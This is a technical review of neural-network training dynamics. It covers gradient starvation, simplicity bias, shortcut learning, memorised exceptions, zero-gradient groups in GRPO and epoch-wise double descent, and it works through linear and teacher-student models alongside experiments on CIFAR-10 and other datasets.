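Starvation explains how a feature learned early could hold back a later one, but not which feature is learned first. Simplicity may determine that. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. In their main synthetic data set, one coordinate needed only one piece. The other 49 needed four each, because the classes alternated in five bands along them. Any one coordinate was enough to classify every example.

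To find out which coordinates a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a coordinate's values across examples, which breaks its connection with the label. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones together didn't change its classifications and barely changed its outputs. The result was the same with 249 complex coordinates and one simple one. But when they removed the simple coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

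They got a similar result with images made by placing a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, though one of them could classify the photographs with 95.4% accuracy when trained on those alone. Neither combining networks into an ensemble nor training on adversarial examples helped on these data sets.

Removing the simple feature is the most informative control in this literature. It shows that the complex features could be learned from the available data, and that the simple feature's presence prevented the network from learning them. But the control does not identify the mechanism, because starvation predicts this result and so does any theory in which the simple feature changes the final solution.

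Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, using the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), where u is the margin. Under this loss, an example contributes its full gradient until its margin reaches 1, and nothing after that. Learning therefore stops once a simple feature gives every example a margin of 1. In the theorem, the weights on a three-band coordinate hardly move from their random starting values. This kind of starvation does not depend on cross-entropy, although the slow decline of the residual does.

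Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex ones are more accurate. In another data set, the simple coordinate predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, and the complex ones, now with seven bands, always did. Even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay, the networks used only the simple coordinate and scored about 95% on test data. They fitted between 98% and 99.9% of the training examples, more than the simple coordinate allows, presumably by memorising most of the exceptions.

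Puli and colleagues observe that simplicity bias describes early training without explaining why the network does not learn the better feature later. Starvation could explain this, so the two ideas are more complementary than opposed. The extreme form of the bias may be partly a product of the data used to test for it. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that the evidence for this extreme form comes from semi-synthetic data sets, because it is hard to say what the features of natural data are.

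Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that earlier work often varied together. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a spurious feature that was right no more often, then made the spurious feature more available by enlarging it. They compared each network's reliance on the two features with that of the statistically optimal classifier, because some reliance on a spurious feature can be optimal, as in Colored MNIST.

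Networks with nonlinear units relied too much on the more available feature, and deeper networks did so more. If the features differed enough in size, the networks relied mainly on the spurious one even when it was less predictive. The same happened in a ResNet18 classifying pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where a shape's availability was the number of pixels it covered. On Waterbirds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising birds in front of the wrong background.

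In Hermann and colleagues' theory for a very wide ReLU network, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product A · m, where A is the feature's size and m is half the distance between the two class averages, measured in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has m = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has m = 1.04, so the less predictive feature dominates once it is 1.24 times as large as the other. However, the theory relies on several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative of the quantity they analyse. The theory indicates the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

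Hermann and colleagues found hardly any such bias in linear models, whereas Puli and colleagues' linear classifier failed because of a large spurious coordinate. The difference comes from the data. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, the classes overlap, so cross-entropy has a finite optimum, and a linear model can cancel any change in a feature's size by rescaling one weight. Their inputs also lack the noise coordinates that Puli and colleagues' classifier used to memorise exceptions.

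Hermann and colleagues object that strength, as defined in *Gradient Starvation*, confounds predictivity with availability. This seems too harsh a criticism of the formal definition. The strengths are the singular values of YΦ, and multiplying the rows of Φ by labels of ±1 leaves those values unchanged. Strength therefore contains no information about the labels and is closer to availability. Predictivity and availability may still be hard to separate in a trained network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a spurious label rose as that label agreed more often with the true one.

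### Memorised exceptions

When a spurious feature sometimes disagrees with the label, the exceptions keep producing gradient until the network fits them, and how it fits them depends on what else the inputs contain. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) showed this with two versions of a simple classification task. In both, the core feature always followed the label, apart from small fluctuations, while the spurious feature was five times as large and agreed with the label 90% of the time. In one version the inputs contained only these two features, and in the other they also contained random noise that differed from example to example.

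In both versions the classifier learned the spurious feature first. Without the noise, it could fit the exceptions only by shifting its weight to the core feature, and it eventually classified new exceptions correctly. This is a small case of delayed generalisation, where the core feature takes over late because the examples that need it still produce gradient. With the noise, the classifier memorised the exceptions, as in the linear task of Puli and colleagues, and kept misclassifying new ones.

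The comparison shows that memorisation matters, but it cannot distinguish starvation from the large-margin theory of Puli and colleagues, in which the final solution matters more than the path to it. Both theories predict success without noise coordinates, because any solution that separates the classes must then use the core feature. The accompanying theorem of Bayat and colleagues also concerns the final solution, in the limit of very weak weight decay, and does not follow the gradient over time. The image experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues provides stronger evidence that the path matters, because repeating examples increased reliance on a spurious feature without changing the max-margin solution.

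Bayat and colleagues looked for memorisation in a network trained on Waterbirds. Their score estimates how much the network's confidence in a training example would drop if it were trained without that example. Birds on the unusual background had higher scores than birds on the usual one, as the theory predicts. That alone does not prove that memorisation caused the poor generalisation, because the network also has fewer similar pictures to learn from when a picture is rare.

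Their remedy, memorisation-aware training, changes the loss according to how well other networks do on examples they have not seen. They first train two networks on different halves of the data and use each to predict the labels of the other half. These predictions are then built into the outputs of a new network during training. In a task with two classes, the adjusted margin is

u′ = u + log(p̄ / (1 − p̄))

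where p̄ is the probability that the held-out prediction, after calibration, gives to the recorded label. If p̄ = 0.9, the example gets an extra margin of 2.2 at no cost and contributes less gradient. If p̄ = 0.1, the network has to produce 2.2 more margin by itself to reach the same loss. The examples that a spurious feature misclassifies therefore keep more of their gradient for longer.

When group labels were used to choose the settings, this raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA. Without them, the gain on CivilComments was less than one percentage point. Baselines also vary widely between papers. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy under ordinary training was 40% in Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment, 47% in Bayat and colleagues' and 73% in Puli and colleagues', which was carefully tuned.

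Whether memorisation starves a core feature can depend on how strong the nuisance features are. In a regression task with noisy labels, Bayat and colleagues varied only the size of the nuisance features, which were example-specific noise in the inputs. When this noise was small, the model learned the true function and used the noise only to fit the errors in the labels, so it still predicted well on new inputs. When the noise was ten times larger, the model relied on it instead of fully learning the true function. With no input noise, the model could fit the wrong labels only by distorting the function it learned, and it predicted poorly everywhere.

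### The term in language-model training

By 2026 researchers were also using the term "gradient starvation" for problems in training language models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, and its loss adds up the cross-entropy of each token, a word or piece of a word. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, argues that common, easy tokens take up most of the training, while the rare tokens that decide whether a piece of reasoning is correct get too little. It proposes giving easy tokens less weight in the loss and informative ones more.

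The concern is plausible early in training, when easy tokens still have a large loss and greatly outnumber the rest. It is less convincing later, because a hundred tokens that the model predicts with 99% confidence produce at most about as much gradient as one that it gets completely wrong. Shen and colleagues assert that the gradient from easy tokens is much larger, but they support this with citations rather than a measurement. Easy and rare tokens also occupy different positions in the text, and each position has its own loss, so learning to predict a comma does not directly reduce the residual on the number that follows it. The rare tokens are therefore slow features, learned late because they are infrequent. Starvation in the original sense would require a superficial cue that already predicts the rare token itself.

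In reinforcement learning the name refers to a different fault. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common method for training models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes a group of G answers to a problem, a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the group produces no gradient. For a problem that the model solves with probability q, this happens with probability

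q^G + (1 − q)^G

In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a group of answers produces no gradient. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights, on the GSM8K school mathematics problems, with four answers per group. The model initially solved about a quarter of the problems. At that rate, if all problems were equally hard, the formula would give 32% of groups without gradient, but the share in a logged run was 69%. An excess is expected when problems differ in difficulty, because the model nearly always fails on some and nearly always succeeds on others.

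The remedy gives each right answer +1 and each wrong answer −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. Over seven runs, average test accuracy was 73.8% with this change and 28.4% with the standard method, compared with 25.5% before training. Most of that gap came from the small groups. With eight answers per group, accuracy was 85.8% with the change and 81.7% with the standard method.

Here the gradient vanishes because the algorithm subtracts an average, not because one learned feature suppresses another. Spectral decoupling would not address this, since overconfident outputs do not cause the missing gradient. Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, extend the term to another case. They retrained a drone detector on thermal images that contained almost no large targets, and its ability to find large ones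 collapsed within an epoch. They suggest this may have happened because the new data had too few large targets to supply a gradient that would maintain the ability.

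## How can different learning speeds make test error rise and then fall?

Starvation can delay a feature or keep a network from ever learning it, but neither outcome makes test error rise. The simplest model in which test error rises and then falls again is linear regression with squared error, which involves no starvation. Gradient descent learns this model's strong features quickly and its weak ones slowly. Heckel and Yilmaz derived a formula for the model's test error over time and argued that deep networks show double descent for a similar reason.

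### One U-shaped curve for each feature

Suppose that each example has d independent features with mean zero, and that feature i has variance s_i², so s_i is its strength. The label is a weighted sum of the features, with true weights θ_i*, plus random noise of variance σ². If the model's weights are θ_i, its expected squared error on new examples is

σ² + Σ s_i² (θ_i* − θ_i)²

The part above σ² is the excess risk, and each feature contributes its own term to it.

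Training starts with every weight at zero. When there are many more examples than features, the features are nearly uncorrelated in the training set, and each weight follows its own equation:

θ_i(t+1) − θ_i* = (1 − ηs_i²)(θ_i(t) − θ_i*) + ηg_i

Here g_i is the average, over the training examples, of feature i multiplied by the label noise. It would be zero with infinitely many examples. In a finite training set it has a variance of s_i²σ²/n, because the noise happens to correlate slightly with every feature. Training therefore pulls the weight towards θ_i* + g_i/s_i² instead of the true value. Let q_i = (1 − ηs_i²)^t be the share of this distance that the weight still has to cover. Then

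θ_i(t) − θ_i* = −q_i θ_i* + (1 − q_i) g_i/s_i²

Squaring this, multiplying by s_i² and averaging over the noise gives the feature's expected contribution to the excess risk:

U_i(t) = s_i²(θ_i*)² (1 − ηs_i²)^(2t) + (σ²/n)(1 − (1 − ηs_i²)^t)²

The part that falls over time is bias, which comes from not having learned the feature yet. The part that rises is variance, which comes from using the feature to fit noise. Their sum is U-shaped, with its lowest point where

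q_i = (σ²/n) / (s_i²(θ_i*)² + σ²/n)

The variance ends at σ²/n for every feature. Noise causes a larger error in the weight of a weak feature, but that weight has less effect on the prediction, and the two effects cancel. If two features explain the same amount of the label, their curves have the same depth and final height, and strength affects only how early each curve reaches its minimum. The sum of two such curves can fall, rise and fall again.

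Heckel and Yilmaz prove that, with high probability, the true risk is close to σ² + ΣU_i when d is much smaller than n. In their simulations with 700 features and 4,200 examples, the formula slightly underestimated the risk but had the right shape, and it became more accurate with 7,000 examples.

### A worked example

Heckel and Yilmaz illustrate the formula with two features. The strong one has s₁ = 1 and θ₁* = 1.5, the weak one has s₂ = 0.15 and θ₂* = 10, and the learning rate is 0.05. Each feature accounts for 2.25 of the label's variance, so they are equally valuable. But 1 − ηs² is 0.95 for the strong feature and 0.998875 for the weak one, so gradient descent learns the strong feature about 46 times as fast.

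Let σ²/n be 1, a value chosen here for illustration. Each curve then reaches its minimum of 0.69 when q = 1/3.25, or about 0.31. The strong feature gets there at step 23 and the weak one at about step 1,047. The excess risk develops as follows:

| Step | Strong feature | Weak feature | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 27 | 0.70 | 2.12 | 2.82 |
| 60 | 0.91 | 1.97 | 2.88 |
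| 1,050 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.69 |
| end | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Between steps 27 and 60, the strong feature's contribution to the excess risk rises by 0.21 because its weight is fitting noise. The weak feature's contribution falls by only 0.15, so the total rises slightly. After that, the strong feature's contribution can rise little further, and the total falls for almost a thousand steps. Eventually the weak feature overfits as well, and the excess risk climbs to 2. Stopping at the first minimum would give a worse model than never stopping. A larger learning rate for the weak feature alone could make the two minima coincide, which would lower the excess risk to 1.38.

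The bump disappears when there is less noise. With σ²/n = 0.1, the strong feature's contribution rises by only 0.004 after its minimum, far too little to offset the progress on the weak feature. The excess risk falls steadily from 4.5 to 0.196 near step 2,800 and then rises slightly to 0.2.

In this example, a bump requires σ²/n to be above about 0.73. With 100 examples, σ² would have to be above about 73, which is sixteen times the variance that the two features explain. A bump requires less noise relative to the signal when many strong features overfit together. In the 700-feature simulation, 600 features had strength 1 and true weight 1, and the other 100 had strength 0.1 and true weight 10. With 4,200 examples, the formula gives a bump once the noise variance is about half the signal variance.

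### Why the fast feature has to overfit

Different learning speeds are not enough to produce the second fall in test error. Olmin and Lindsten (2024) worked out what else is necessary in *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks*. They consider features whose weights grow from zero and end up too large because of noise. Let ρ be the share of a feature's final weight that is excess, and q the share still to be learned. The feature's error is then proportional to (q − ρ)², which reaches its minimum at q = ρ. Plotted against training time, the error curve is convex (it bends upwards) until q = ρ/2, and then starts to level off.

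A sum of convex curves is convex and cannot have two separate minima. Double descent with two features therefore requires the fast feature's curve to start levelling off before the slow feature reaches its minimum. Translated into times, this condition becomes

log(2/ρ₁) ≤ (s₁²/s₂²) log(1/ρ₂)

where feature 1 is the fast one. With ρ₁ = 0.5 and ρ₂ = 0.8, values that Olmin and Lindsten use in their simulations, gradient descent has to learn feature 1 at least 6.2 times as fast as feature 2. If ρ₁ = 0, the left side is infinite and no difference in speed will do. When the fast feature doesn't overfit, its error only falls, and there is nothing to push the total up.

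The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Olmin and Lindsten found that when the features differed greatly, one error curve often dominated the sum and hid the bump. To make the bump visible, they gave the model nine copies of one weight and one copy of the other.

They also extended the analysis to two-layer linear networks, where a feature's effective weight is the product of a weight in each layer. Learning speed then depends on both the feature's variance in the inputs and how strongly it covaries with the label. A product of two small weights also grows slowly at first, so a feature's error can stay on a plateau before it drops. This can also produce double descent, but only if the fast feature overfits, so that its error passes its minimum while the slow feature's error is still on its plateau. These results require initial weights specially chosen to keep the features independent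 throughout training.

For nonlinear networks the theory is weaker. Heckel and Yilmaz derive an upper bound on the test error of a wide two-layer ReLU network trained on n examples. The bound has a falling bias term and a rising variance term for each of n directions, but this does not prove that the test error itself descends twice. The theorem also requires the width to grow at least as fast as n¹⁰, which is 10²⁰ for a hundred examples. Their simulation of a two-layer network is more persuasive. The labels came from a noiseless linear rule, gradient descent learned the output layer faster than the hidden layer, and the test error showed double descent.

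### The teacher-student model

A fast feature can overfit even when all the labels are correct, because the model can use it to fit whatever the slow features do not yet account for. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a teacher-student model, in which a fixed linear "teacher" generates the labels and a linear "student" learns from them. The student receives the teacher's inputs after a matrix has enlarged some directions and shrunk others, so it learns the enlarged directions faster.

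Two numbers are enough to track the student's test error. Let y* be the teacher's output without noise, scaled to have variance 1, and let ŷ be the student's output. The alignment R is the average of y*ŷ, and the norm Q is the average of ŷ². Expanding the square gives

½ E[(y* − ŷ)²] = ½(1 + Q − 2R)

An untrained student has R = Q = 0 and an error of 0.5, while a perfect one has R = Q = 1 and an error of zero. Overfitting increases Q without a matching increase in R, so the student's output varies more without following the teacher more closely.

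Pezeshki and colleagues then divide the features into two groups, one κ times as strong as the other. The part of the label that depends on the slow group acts as noise for the fast group, and this noise fades only as the student learns the slow group.

Suppose, for example, that each group contains half of the features, there are 1.5 times as many examples as features, the labels contain no noise, and κ is very large. The error first falls from 0.5 to about 0.33 as the student learns the fast group. The student then uses the fast group to fit the unexplained half of the labels. This leaves R at 0.5 but raises Q to 0.75, so the error rises to 0.375. Much later, the student learns the slow group and the error falls to zero.

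Pezeshki and colleagues plot R against Q for several values of κ. All the paths start at the origin, pass a point of low error and head towards an overfitted state. For moderate κ, the path then bends towards a third point with lower error, and this bend is the second descent. For κ = 100,000, the path stops at the overfitted state because training ends before the student learns the slow group, so the result looks like ordinary overfitting even though a better solution exists.

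They compared the model with ResNet18 networks trained for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise, averaging over 50 runs. They varied the weight decay λ and found three patterns. With strong weight decay, the networks learned without overfitting. With a medium amount, the test error was U-shaped, and with little weight decay it had two descents. The teacher-student model with κ = 100 produces the same three patterns. In its equations, λ and 1/(ηt) add up to a single quantity, so weight decay has a similar effect to stopping early, and strong weight decay prevents the student from ever learning the slow group. (The paper describes κ = 100 as a hundredfold difference in speed, but its equations scale time by the square of the strength, which makes the difference ten-thousandfold.)

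The match is qualitative, and nobody measured fast and slow features inside the ResNet. It also doesn't show that different learning speeds are the cause. Weight decay also limits how many examples a network can fit, so the effective model complexity hypothesis predicts the same three patterns.

*Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) offers a hint from outside image recognition, using classifiers that sort simulated particle collisions into four types. The large models showed epoch-wise double descent when trained on data with the natural, very unequal frequencies of the four types, but not when the types were equally common. The paper suggests that imbalance changes how fast the network learns individual features, which is plausible because features of a rare class get few updates. However, the unbalanced set had 7 million examples and the balanced one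 800,000, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of imbalance.

### Slow features and starved features

In the two-feature regression, the weak feature is slow but not starved. Its curve U₂ does not depend on the strong feature, so it would still reach its minimum at about step 1,047 without the strong feature. Under cross-entropy, by contrast, a strong feature that occurs in the same examples lowers their residuals, so removing it would make the network learn the weak feature sooner. Removing the strong feature and checking whether the timing changes could therefore distinguish a slow feature from a starved one.

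*Gradient Starvation* describes features as being learned independently under squared error, but this applies only to orthogonal directions of the training data, not to every pair of features a person might name. If fur and ears occur in the same photographs, learning fur reduces the errors on those photographs even under squared error, which leaves less gradient for ears. In the extreme case, there are enough fast features to fit all n examples on their own. The training error then reaches zero, and no gradient remains for the slow features. Pezeshki and colleagues mention this possibility as a subject for future work and connect it with grokking.

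Gradient starvation alone can delay or prevent a fall in test error, but it doesn't explain a rise. Suppose a fast feature improves predictions without overfitting but starves a slow feature that would improve them further. Test error falls while the network learns the fast feature, then levels off. If some gradient remains, the network eventually learns the slow feature and the error falls again. Otherwise, it never learns the slow feature and the error stays level. For test error to rise, the network must learn something harmful, such as using its fast features to fit noise.

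Starvation could still make a bump larger. In the worked example, progress on the weak feature offsets most of the error added by overfitting the strong one. If starvation held the weak feature at its starting point, the excess risk would rise from 2.94 to 3.25, an increase of 0.31 instead of 0.06. But starvation also makes the second fall harder to explain. Once a network trained with cross-entropy has confidently fitted every example, including the mislabelled ones, all the residuals are small, so a second descent depends on the little gradient that slow features still get.

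### A rise caused by noisy steps

Borkar (2025), in *A dynamic view of some anomalous phenomena in SGD*, also relies on two speeds but gives another reason for the rise. He starts from a theorem that a sufficiently smooth function of very many variables depends mostly on a small share of them. He therefore assumes that the loss depends strongly on some of the network's weights and only weakly on the rest:

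loss = f(w_fast, ε w_slow), with ε much smaller than 1

The gradient with respect to the slow weights has a factor of ε, so their effective learning rate is εη even though all the weights use the same η. Mathematicians call this two-time-scale stochastic approximation and have a well-developed theory of its long-run behaviour.

Borkar divides training into three stages. In the first, the fast weights approach their best values while the slow weights hardly move, which produces the first descent. In the second, both sets of weights change at similar rates. Because each step uses a random batch, the fast weights jitter around their best values by an amount proportional to √η. This jitter disturbs the slow weights far more than other errors do, and Borkar believes it causes the rise, or the flat stretch seen in grokking. In the third stage, the fast weights stay near the best values for the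 current slow weights, and the slow weights descend, producing the second descent.

He says the argument is not a theorem, partly because it controls the average size of the jitter, not the path of a single run. He reports no experiments.

Borkar's theory has serious gaps as an explanation of epoch-wise double descent. The function f stands for the expected loss, so the theory does not distinguish training error from test error and leaves out overfitting. It also does not explain why label noise matters so much in the image experiments. Jitter cannot be necessary for a double descent, since the linear models produce one with exact gradients and no random batches. Training a network on the full data set at every step would test the theory directly. If Borkar is right, the bump in test error should shrink or vanish.

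### Is longer training like a bigger model?

Nakkiran and colleagues instead tied the peak to the point where effective model complexity, the number of examples that a training procedure can fit, passes n. Heckel and Yilmaz's regression is a counterexample to this as a general mechanism. A linear model with d weights can fit only about d noisy labels exactly, however long it trains, so when d is far below n, its effective complexity stays far below n too. Under the hypothesis, more training should then only lower the test error, yet the error can rise and then fall. Olmin and Lindsten note that this agrees with observations going back to a 1991 paper by Baldi and Chauvin.

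This shows that double descent over training time can occur without the model ever interpolating its data, as Pezeshki and colleagues also conclude. They interpret the peak as the moment when the fast features have overfitted and the slow ones have not yet compensated. The result does not strictly refute the hypothesis, because Nakkiran and colleagues proposed it only for neural networks and natural data.

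In another linear model, Stephenson and Lee found epoch-wise double descent only when the number of features was close to the number of examples, which seems to support Nakkiran and colleagues. But they also had to put the label noise only on the strong directions of the training data, whereas the noise in Heckel and Yilmaz's model affects all features.

Both differences arise because the unequal strengths have different sources in the two models. In Stephenson and Lee's model, all features have the same true variance, and some directions are weak only by chance in the training sample. With a hundred times as many examples as features, the variances along the sample's directions range only from about 0.81 to 1.21, so gradient descent learns them all at similar speeds. With equal numbers, they range from nearly 0 to 4, so a ratio near one matters here because it creates slow directions. These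 directions have their full variance in new data, so any noise fitted along them greatly increases test error. The second descent happens only if they are nearly free of noise. In Heckel and Yilmaz's model, the weak features are weak in new data too, which limits the increase in test error.

Heckel and Yilmaz also tested the hypothesis on a real network. As models grow, bias usually keeps falling while variance rises to a peak and then declines, and this decline produces the second fall in test error. If longer training worked like a bigger model, variance should also decline late in training. They measured bias and variance for a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. Variance kept growing throughout training, so the second fall in test error must have come from a fall in bias, as it would if the network were learning something new.

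The effective-complexity hypothesis still correctly predicts that the peak in test error moves with the point where the network fits its training set. The account based on learning speeds can accommodate this, because in a network large enough to memorise its data, the harm from fitting noise should stop growing roughly when the network has fitted all the noise. Improvements from slowly learned features can then bring test error down. But the linear formula doesn't require the peak to be there, so the effective-complexity hypothesis makes the more precise prediction about when the peak occurs in deep networks.

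### What independent features leave out

The measurements on the convolutional network do not entirely fit the linear theory either. In the formula for U_i, each feature's bias only falls, so the total bias can only fall, but the network's bias fell, rose and fell again. The average prediction over many training sets therefore got worse for a while, which a sum of independent features cannot reproduce.

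Chou and colleagues divide a network into an encoder, which turns an input into a list of numbers called its representation, and a readout, the final layer that turns this list into an answer. In their account, the readout adapts quickly and tends to fit the training examples, while the representation improves more slowly. Heckel and Yilmaz used a different method and similarly found that their convolutional network learned its final layer faster than the earlier ones. In the double descent that Chou and colleagues studied, however, the representation also deteriorated for part of the training, and the readout was poorly matched to it. They attribute both problems to the unusual training setup.

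A further difficulty is that test loss can fall after a network has fitted the noise. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong, and measured the loss on correctly labelled and mislabelled images separately. For the first 100 epochs, the largest network learned only the correct labels. From then until about epoch 7,000, it also fitted the wrong ones, and its test loss rose. The test loss fell again only after the network had fitted the wrong labels well. The two smaller networks eventually fitted the data about as well, but their test loss never fell a second time.

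Kubo and colleagues argue that differences in learning speed cannot explain why a network predicts well after fitting noisy labels perfectly, but this is only partly right. In the worked example, test error falls a second time even after the strong feature has absorbed all the noise it can, because the weak feature brings a separate improvement. However, the earlier damage remains in the formula, where the strong feature's contribution stays at 1.00 for the rest of training. If a network can fit the wrong labels and also limit the harm they do, it must be doing something the linear model does not describe.

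Kubo and colleagues suggest how this might work. For each class, they compared the network's average internal activity on correctly labelled images with its activity on mislabelled ones. The two diverged during training, especially in the layers near the output. Activity on test images that the network classified correctly resembled activity on the correctly labelled group. The network may therefore handle memorised exceptions separately, so that they interfere less with new images. However, the middle-sized network separated the two groups about as well and showed no second fall in test error, so separation alone is not enough to produce one.

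## What brings on the second fall in test error, and what removes it?

Test error can fall a second time only if the network still has something useful to learn after it has learned something harmful. Stephenson and Lee calculated how much label noise a second fall requires in a linear model, then looked for the same thresholds in ResNet18 networks. Like Heckel and Yilmaz, they also tried to eliminate double descent, which tests its cause more directly than comparing predicted and observed curves.

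### A model with noise in the strong directions only

Stephenson and Lee's model has n training examples, each with d independent features of variance 1. A random linear rule generates the labels, and gradient descent fits them with squared error, starting from zero weights. Because the features all have the same true variance, directions differ in learning speed only through chance variation in the sample. Stephenson and Lee add noise only to directions whose sample variance, ℓ, is at least 1, the average.

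Let q = (1 − ηℓ)^t be the share of a direction that the model has not yet learned at step t. On a scale where an unlearned direction contributes 1 to the test error, the contributions are

q², for directions with ℓ < 1

q² + (σ²/ℓ)(1 − q)², for directions with ℓ ≥ 1

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in each strong direction. Averaging over the values of ℓ that random data produces gives the test error at every step.

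The formula shows that the second fall depends heavily on keeping noise out of the weak directions. A noisy direction with ℓ = 0.01 and σ² = 1 would contribute 100 once learned, compared with 1 if the model never learned it. Stephenson and Lee found no double descent in their model when the noise affected every direction equally.

Random mislabelling may not put the noise in the strong directions. Stephenson and Lee argue informally that it does not affect all directions equally, because only some of the examples have wrong labels, but this is a weak justification. If the mislabelled examples are chosen at random, the noise has the same expected size in every direction of the training data, apart from a part that only shrinks the true signal. By chance, the noise will be larger in some directions, but not in the strong ones in particular. Stephenson and Lee leave open which kind of noise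 best represents wrong labels in a deep network.

### Two noise thresholds

Depending on the noise and on the ratio of features to examples, the model produces four kinds of curve:

| Test error during training | Best time to stop | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Falls throughout | At the end | Little noise |
| Falls, then rises and levels off | At the minimum | More noise, with d well above or below n |
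| Falls, rises, then falls to a new low | At the end | Moderate noise, with d close to n |
| Falls, rises, then falls, but not to a new low | At the first minimum | Heavy noise, with d close to n |

When d is close to n, the shape of the test error curve depends on two noise thresholds. Above the lower threshold, test error rises and then falls a second time. Above the upper threshold, this second fall is smaller than the rise.

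For d = n and very small steps, the formula gives thresholds of about σ² = 1.8 and σ² = 3.5 when the noiseless labels have variance 1. At σ² = 2.5, the test error starts at 1, falls to 0.71, rises to 0.77 and eventually falls to 0.54. At σ² = 4, it falls to 0.79 and ends at 0.87. The second fall is very slow because the sample contains directions with ℓ close to zero. Late in training, halving the remaining distance takes about four times as many steps.

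Just below the lower threshold, the test error falls without interruption to 0.39. Just above it, the error rises very slightly after reaching 0.64, so a rule that stops at the first minimum ends training there. Stephenson and Lee also found this jump in stopping error in their model.

They then trained ResNet18 networks of several widths (64 is standard) on CIFAR-10, with random wrong labels on 0 to 10% of the training images and ten runs for each combination. Without added noise, test error fell throughout training at every width. Networks of width 4 or 32 showed little or no double descent at any noise level. At widths 64 and 92, 2.5% noise produced a small bump in test error, about as large as the ordinary jitter in the curve, and higher noise levels produced a strong one. Test error was lowest at the end of training for noise between 2.5% and 5% at width 64, and between 2.5% and 7.5%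 at width 92. At 10% noise, it was lower at the first minimum than at the end of training.

The order of these outcomes matches the linear model, but the percentages probably depend on how the networks are trained. The earlier *Deep Double Descent* experiments included cases with 10% noise in which the final error was lower than the first minimum. In the linear model, double descent also disappears when d is far above n, so it should disappear in very wide networks. Stephenson and Lee didn't see this, and suggest that their networks may have been too small.

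They also argue that the lower threshold counts against the effective-complexity hypothesis, which ties the peak to the point where a network can just fit its data. It is fair to criticise the hypothesis for leaving out noise, but the lower threshold does not refute it, because the hypothesis is only that test error may rise near that point.

### Do networks learn the noise early?

In Stephenson and Lee's model, the noise is in the directions that gradient descent learns first. In Kubo and colleagues' experiment, however, the networks learned the wrong labels only after the correct ones, and the largest network's test loss rose as it learned the wrong ones.

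The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns directions and the other concerns examples. Wrong labels can distort the weight of a strong feature long before the network memorises any of them, since memorising even one also requires many weak directions. Still, test loss rose as the networks memorised individual labels, which suggests that early distortion of strong features was not the main source of harm in these networks.

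Kubo and colleagues also noticed a single unit in the second hidden layer whose activity grew to more than ten times that of a typical unit. It emerged at about epoch 7,000, when the test loss began its second fall, and its activity depended on the picture's true class rather than on the wrong label. They suggest that such a unit compresses the picture, which leaves the rest of the network free to memorise exceptions. So far, the only evidence linking the unit to the second fall is that they began at about the same time. The two smaller networks developed similar units only just before their runs ended at a million epochs, so a second fall might have followed later. Disabling the unit during the second fall would be a better test.

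### Double descent without wrong labels

Label noise is not always necessary for the second fall in test error. In the teacher-student model of Pezeshki and colleagues, slow features that the student has not yet learned have the same effect, and anything else that a model cannot account for could too.

*Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* provides a possible example. It trained small transformers to estimate the momentum of a jet, a spray of particles from a collision, from the tracks it leaves in a detector. They trained on 40,000 jets for up to 4,000 epochs. Test loss fell, rose and fell again, though not below its first minimum. Nobody had corrupted the labels, but neutral particles leave no tracks, so the tracks cannot determine the momentum exactly. The part of the momentum that the tracks cannot predict would act much like label noise.

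In the same work, double descent also appeared with unbalanced classes but not with balanced ones, though the two data sets differed in size as well. With the batch size of 128 used throughout, one epoch was about 55,000 steps on the unbalanced data and 6,250 on the balanced data, so the balanced run may have had far fewer steps in which to reach a second fall. Drawing 800,000 examples at the natural class frequencies and training for the same number of steps would separate the effect of imbalance from that of size.

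Mixing data from different sources can produce extra peaks in test error as model size grows, even with noiseless labels. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob (2026), in *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data*, studied a linear model with a fixed random first layer of m hidden units and a trained output layer. The data came from two groups that followed the same rule but had inputs of very different magnitudes, as might happen if two hospitals recorded the same measurements in different units.

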